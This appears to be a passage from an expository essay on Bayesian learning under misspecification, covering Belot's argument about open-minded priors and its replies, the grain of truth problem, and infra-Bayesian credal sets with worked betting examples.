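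If the first flip is a tail and the next eleven are heads, the odds reach 1,024 to 1. A tail on flip 13 then drops them below 1 to 5,000. After 23 more heads, they are back at 1,024 to 1, and a tail on flip 37 drops them below 1 to 90 billion. If the coin continues like this, the agent never stops changing its mind. The agent gives this pattern a probability of 0, because a fair coin has no chance of repeatedly producing such long runs of heads, and under every other hypothesis the tails eventually stop.

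Belot calls an agent open-minded about a question like this if further data could always raise its credence to at least 1/2 and other data could always lower it below 1/2. He proves that every open-minded agent never stops changing its mind on some sequences. An agent that isn't open-minded can settle permanently on an answer after finitely many flips, and it then gets some sequences wrong. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many sequences.

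Failure is also "typical" for open-minded agents, meaning that the set of sequences on which they succeed is negligible. This is defined by a game in which two players take turns adding a block of flips, of any finite length, to a sequence. A set of sequences is negligible if the second player can keep the finished sequence out of it, whatever the first player does. Against the agent above, the second player adds heads on each turn until the agent favours "heads forever", and then adds a tail. The agent keeps changing its mind forever, so the set of sequences on which it succeeds is negligible.

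Belot gives a related example in which each day a forecaster announces the probability of snow for the next day, and it snows exactly when she has announced less than 1/2. This is Putnam's construction with weather instead of a die. Every Bayesian forecaster is badly calibrated on typical sequences, meaning that her forecasts don't match how often it snows, yet she is certain that they will.

Belot objects that Bayesianism doesn't let an agent admit that it might fail. He doesn't blame Bayesians for the failure itself, because every other method fails on such questions too. He rejects two defences in advance. Bayesians might dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies, but the agent sees every flip correctly and eventually rules out every false sequence. They might also forbid open-minded priors, but someone who studies a possibly chaotic system can reasonably think that no finite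 record will show whether it is periodic.

### Replies to Belot

The game's standard of typicality is open to doubt. Under this standard, the sequences in which the share of heads approaches 1/2 are also negligible, because the second player can keep the share swinging by adding longer and longer blocks of heads and tails, much as in the coin with doubling runs. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that Belot's conditions are self-defeating because they require extreme opinions about such long-run frequencies. They suggest that an agent is modest if new evidence can resolve its disagreements with others.

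Nielsen and Stewart reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that this misreads Belot. They agree that a rule against being certain of negligible sets would be absurd, since it would forbid anyone to treat a coin as fair. But they argue that Belot needs only the weaker claim that an agent is permitted, not required, to doubt its own success.

They compare this to Bruno de Finetti's lottery, which has one ticket for every whole number. De Finetti thought that a reasonable person could consider such a lottery fair. The usual axioms forbid this because they include countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of infinitely many exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. One ticket must win, so the tickets' probabilities would have to sum to 1. But the sum is 0 if every ticket has probability 0, and infinite if every ticket has the same positive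 probability. De Finetti therefore gave up countable additivity and kept only the rule for finitely many events.

The proof that Bayesian agents must be certain their opinions will converge to the truth also uses countable additivity. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that Bayesians who drop this assumption are free to doubt that they will converge. Nielsen and Stewart extend his point to a large class of priors.

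Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, object that these supposedly modest agents can still become certain of falsehoods. The coin with doubling runs illustrates this kind of failure. Under every hypothesis that the agent with Laplace's rule considers, the share of heads approaches a limit. The agent is certain of this before the first flip and after every later one, but the coin has no such limit. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives probability 0 to being deceived in this way. Without countable additivity, an agent can give deception a positive probability and still, as data come in, treat its growing certainty as a sign of truth. Gong and colleagues do not consider this modest, and their objection seems right, because admitting the risk in advance does not reduce it.

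In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando keeps countable additivity and asks which problems lead to typical failure. A problem is "continuous" if enough data can pin down its answer as precisely as one likes. She finds that success is typical for several kinds of problem that are close to continuous, but that every sufficiently complex class of problems contains some for which failure is typical. Questions that can be settled by finitely many outcomes, such as whether the next ten rolls will all be fours, cause no trouble, because the agent eventually sees the answer. Someone who only wants to forecast the next roll can therefore ignore the question about endless heads, but not the snow example, in which the next outcome depends on the forecast.

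### Agents inside the world they predict

People respond to forecasts, unlike the weather. Suppose Ann and Ben each place a coin on a table. Ann wins if the coins show the same side, and Ben wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's choice exactly and play the best reply, Ann would choose the same side as Ben, and Ben would choose the opposite side from Ann. Both can't happen, so at least one player must predict wrongly.

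In this game, both players forecast correctly if each tosses the coin and expects the other to do the same. In general, though, players need a set of hypotheses wide enough to include the strategies that other players with equally wide hypotheses would choose. Otherwise, their beliefs lack the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. Finding beliefs that contain it is known as the grain of truth problem.

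*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* traces misspecification to what it calls irreflexivity, the principle that an agent can't hold an exact hypothesis about something that takes more computation than the agent can do. If Omega, an imaginary predictor, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of Bob. The same applies to an agent that is part of the world it predicts, because an exact hypothesis about that world would have to cover the agent's own calculations along with everything else.

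One reader of the essay objects that learning doesn't always require exact simulation. Suppose an unknown rule assigns each group of people a number, which is the size of either the largest subgroup whose members all know one another or the largest subgroup whose members are all strangers. No known method calculates either number efficiently for large groups. But the learner can ask about ten people who all know one another. The answer is 10 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so one question identifies the rule. The reader concludes that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole set of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to calculate.

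One reply is that the example is valid but such cases are rare and contrived. On this view, it is extremely implausible that anyone could find a hypothesis space that people can specify in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn from, and that contains an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement, not a proof. The objection also seems limited because a learner who has identified the rule still can't calculate the number for a large group of people, so knowing the true hypothesis doesn't give it good forecasts.

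### Sets of distributions instead of single ones

If an agent can't describe the whole world exactly, it might describe only part of it and leave the rest open. Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, takes this approach. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. The agent chooses the action whose worst expected payoff across the set is highest. Brian Weatherson's reply to Belot, as Zaffora Blando describes it, also replaces precise probabilities with imprecise ones.

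The essay illustrates the idea with a bet. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. It asks one of them, and the other player can bet on the answer or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that he has an even chance on whichever question Omega asks, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and it asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his average result is:

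¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.475

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way in which Omega might choose the question. In the worst case, any bet loses 47.5 cents on average, while refusing always yields zero, so she refuses. She can reach this decision without a model of how Omega thinks, but so could Bob if he considered the cruder hypothesis that he loses three bets out of four. The example therefore doesn't prove that only credal sets can help.

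Credal sets are more useful when an agent can predict one part of the world but not another. Suppose a die lands on four on every odd-numbered roll and follows no computable pattern on the others. A credal set can contain every distribution that gives four probability 1 on the odd-numbered rolls, with no restriction on the rest. The agent can then bet on four on the odd-numbered rolls and decline to bet on the others. Its hypothesis is true, even though the agent couldn't have described the die completely.

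If Omega picks its questions at random, caution means missing out on gains. Bob gains 5 cents per round on average, or about $5 over 100 rounds, while Ingrid still refuses and gains nothing. A cautious agent also often has no single probability to act on. If it knows only that four has a probability of at least 1/2, a six might have any probability from 0 to 1/2. The agent will then pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 on a six, and will refuse to sell one for less than 50 cents.

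A very wide set limits the agent's worst-case loss but gives it little information. If the agent's only hypothesis is the set of all possible sequences of rolls, the forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss assigns 1/6 to every face on every roll. On the die that always lands on four, the agent then loses 2.58 bits per roll forever. To learn anything, it also needs narrower sets, which can leave out the truth. If it has only the set of all averages of the unequal softened "one" and "six", its most cautious forecast is one of those averages, so the error floor of 5.64 bits per roll remains.
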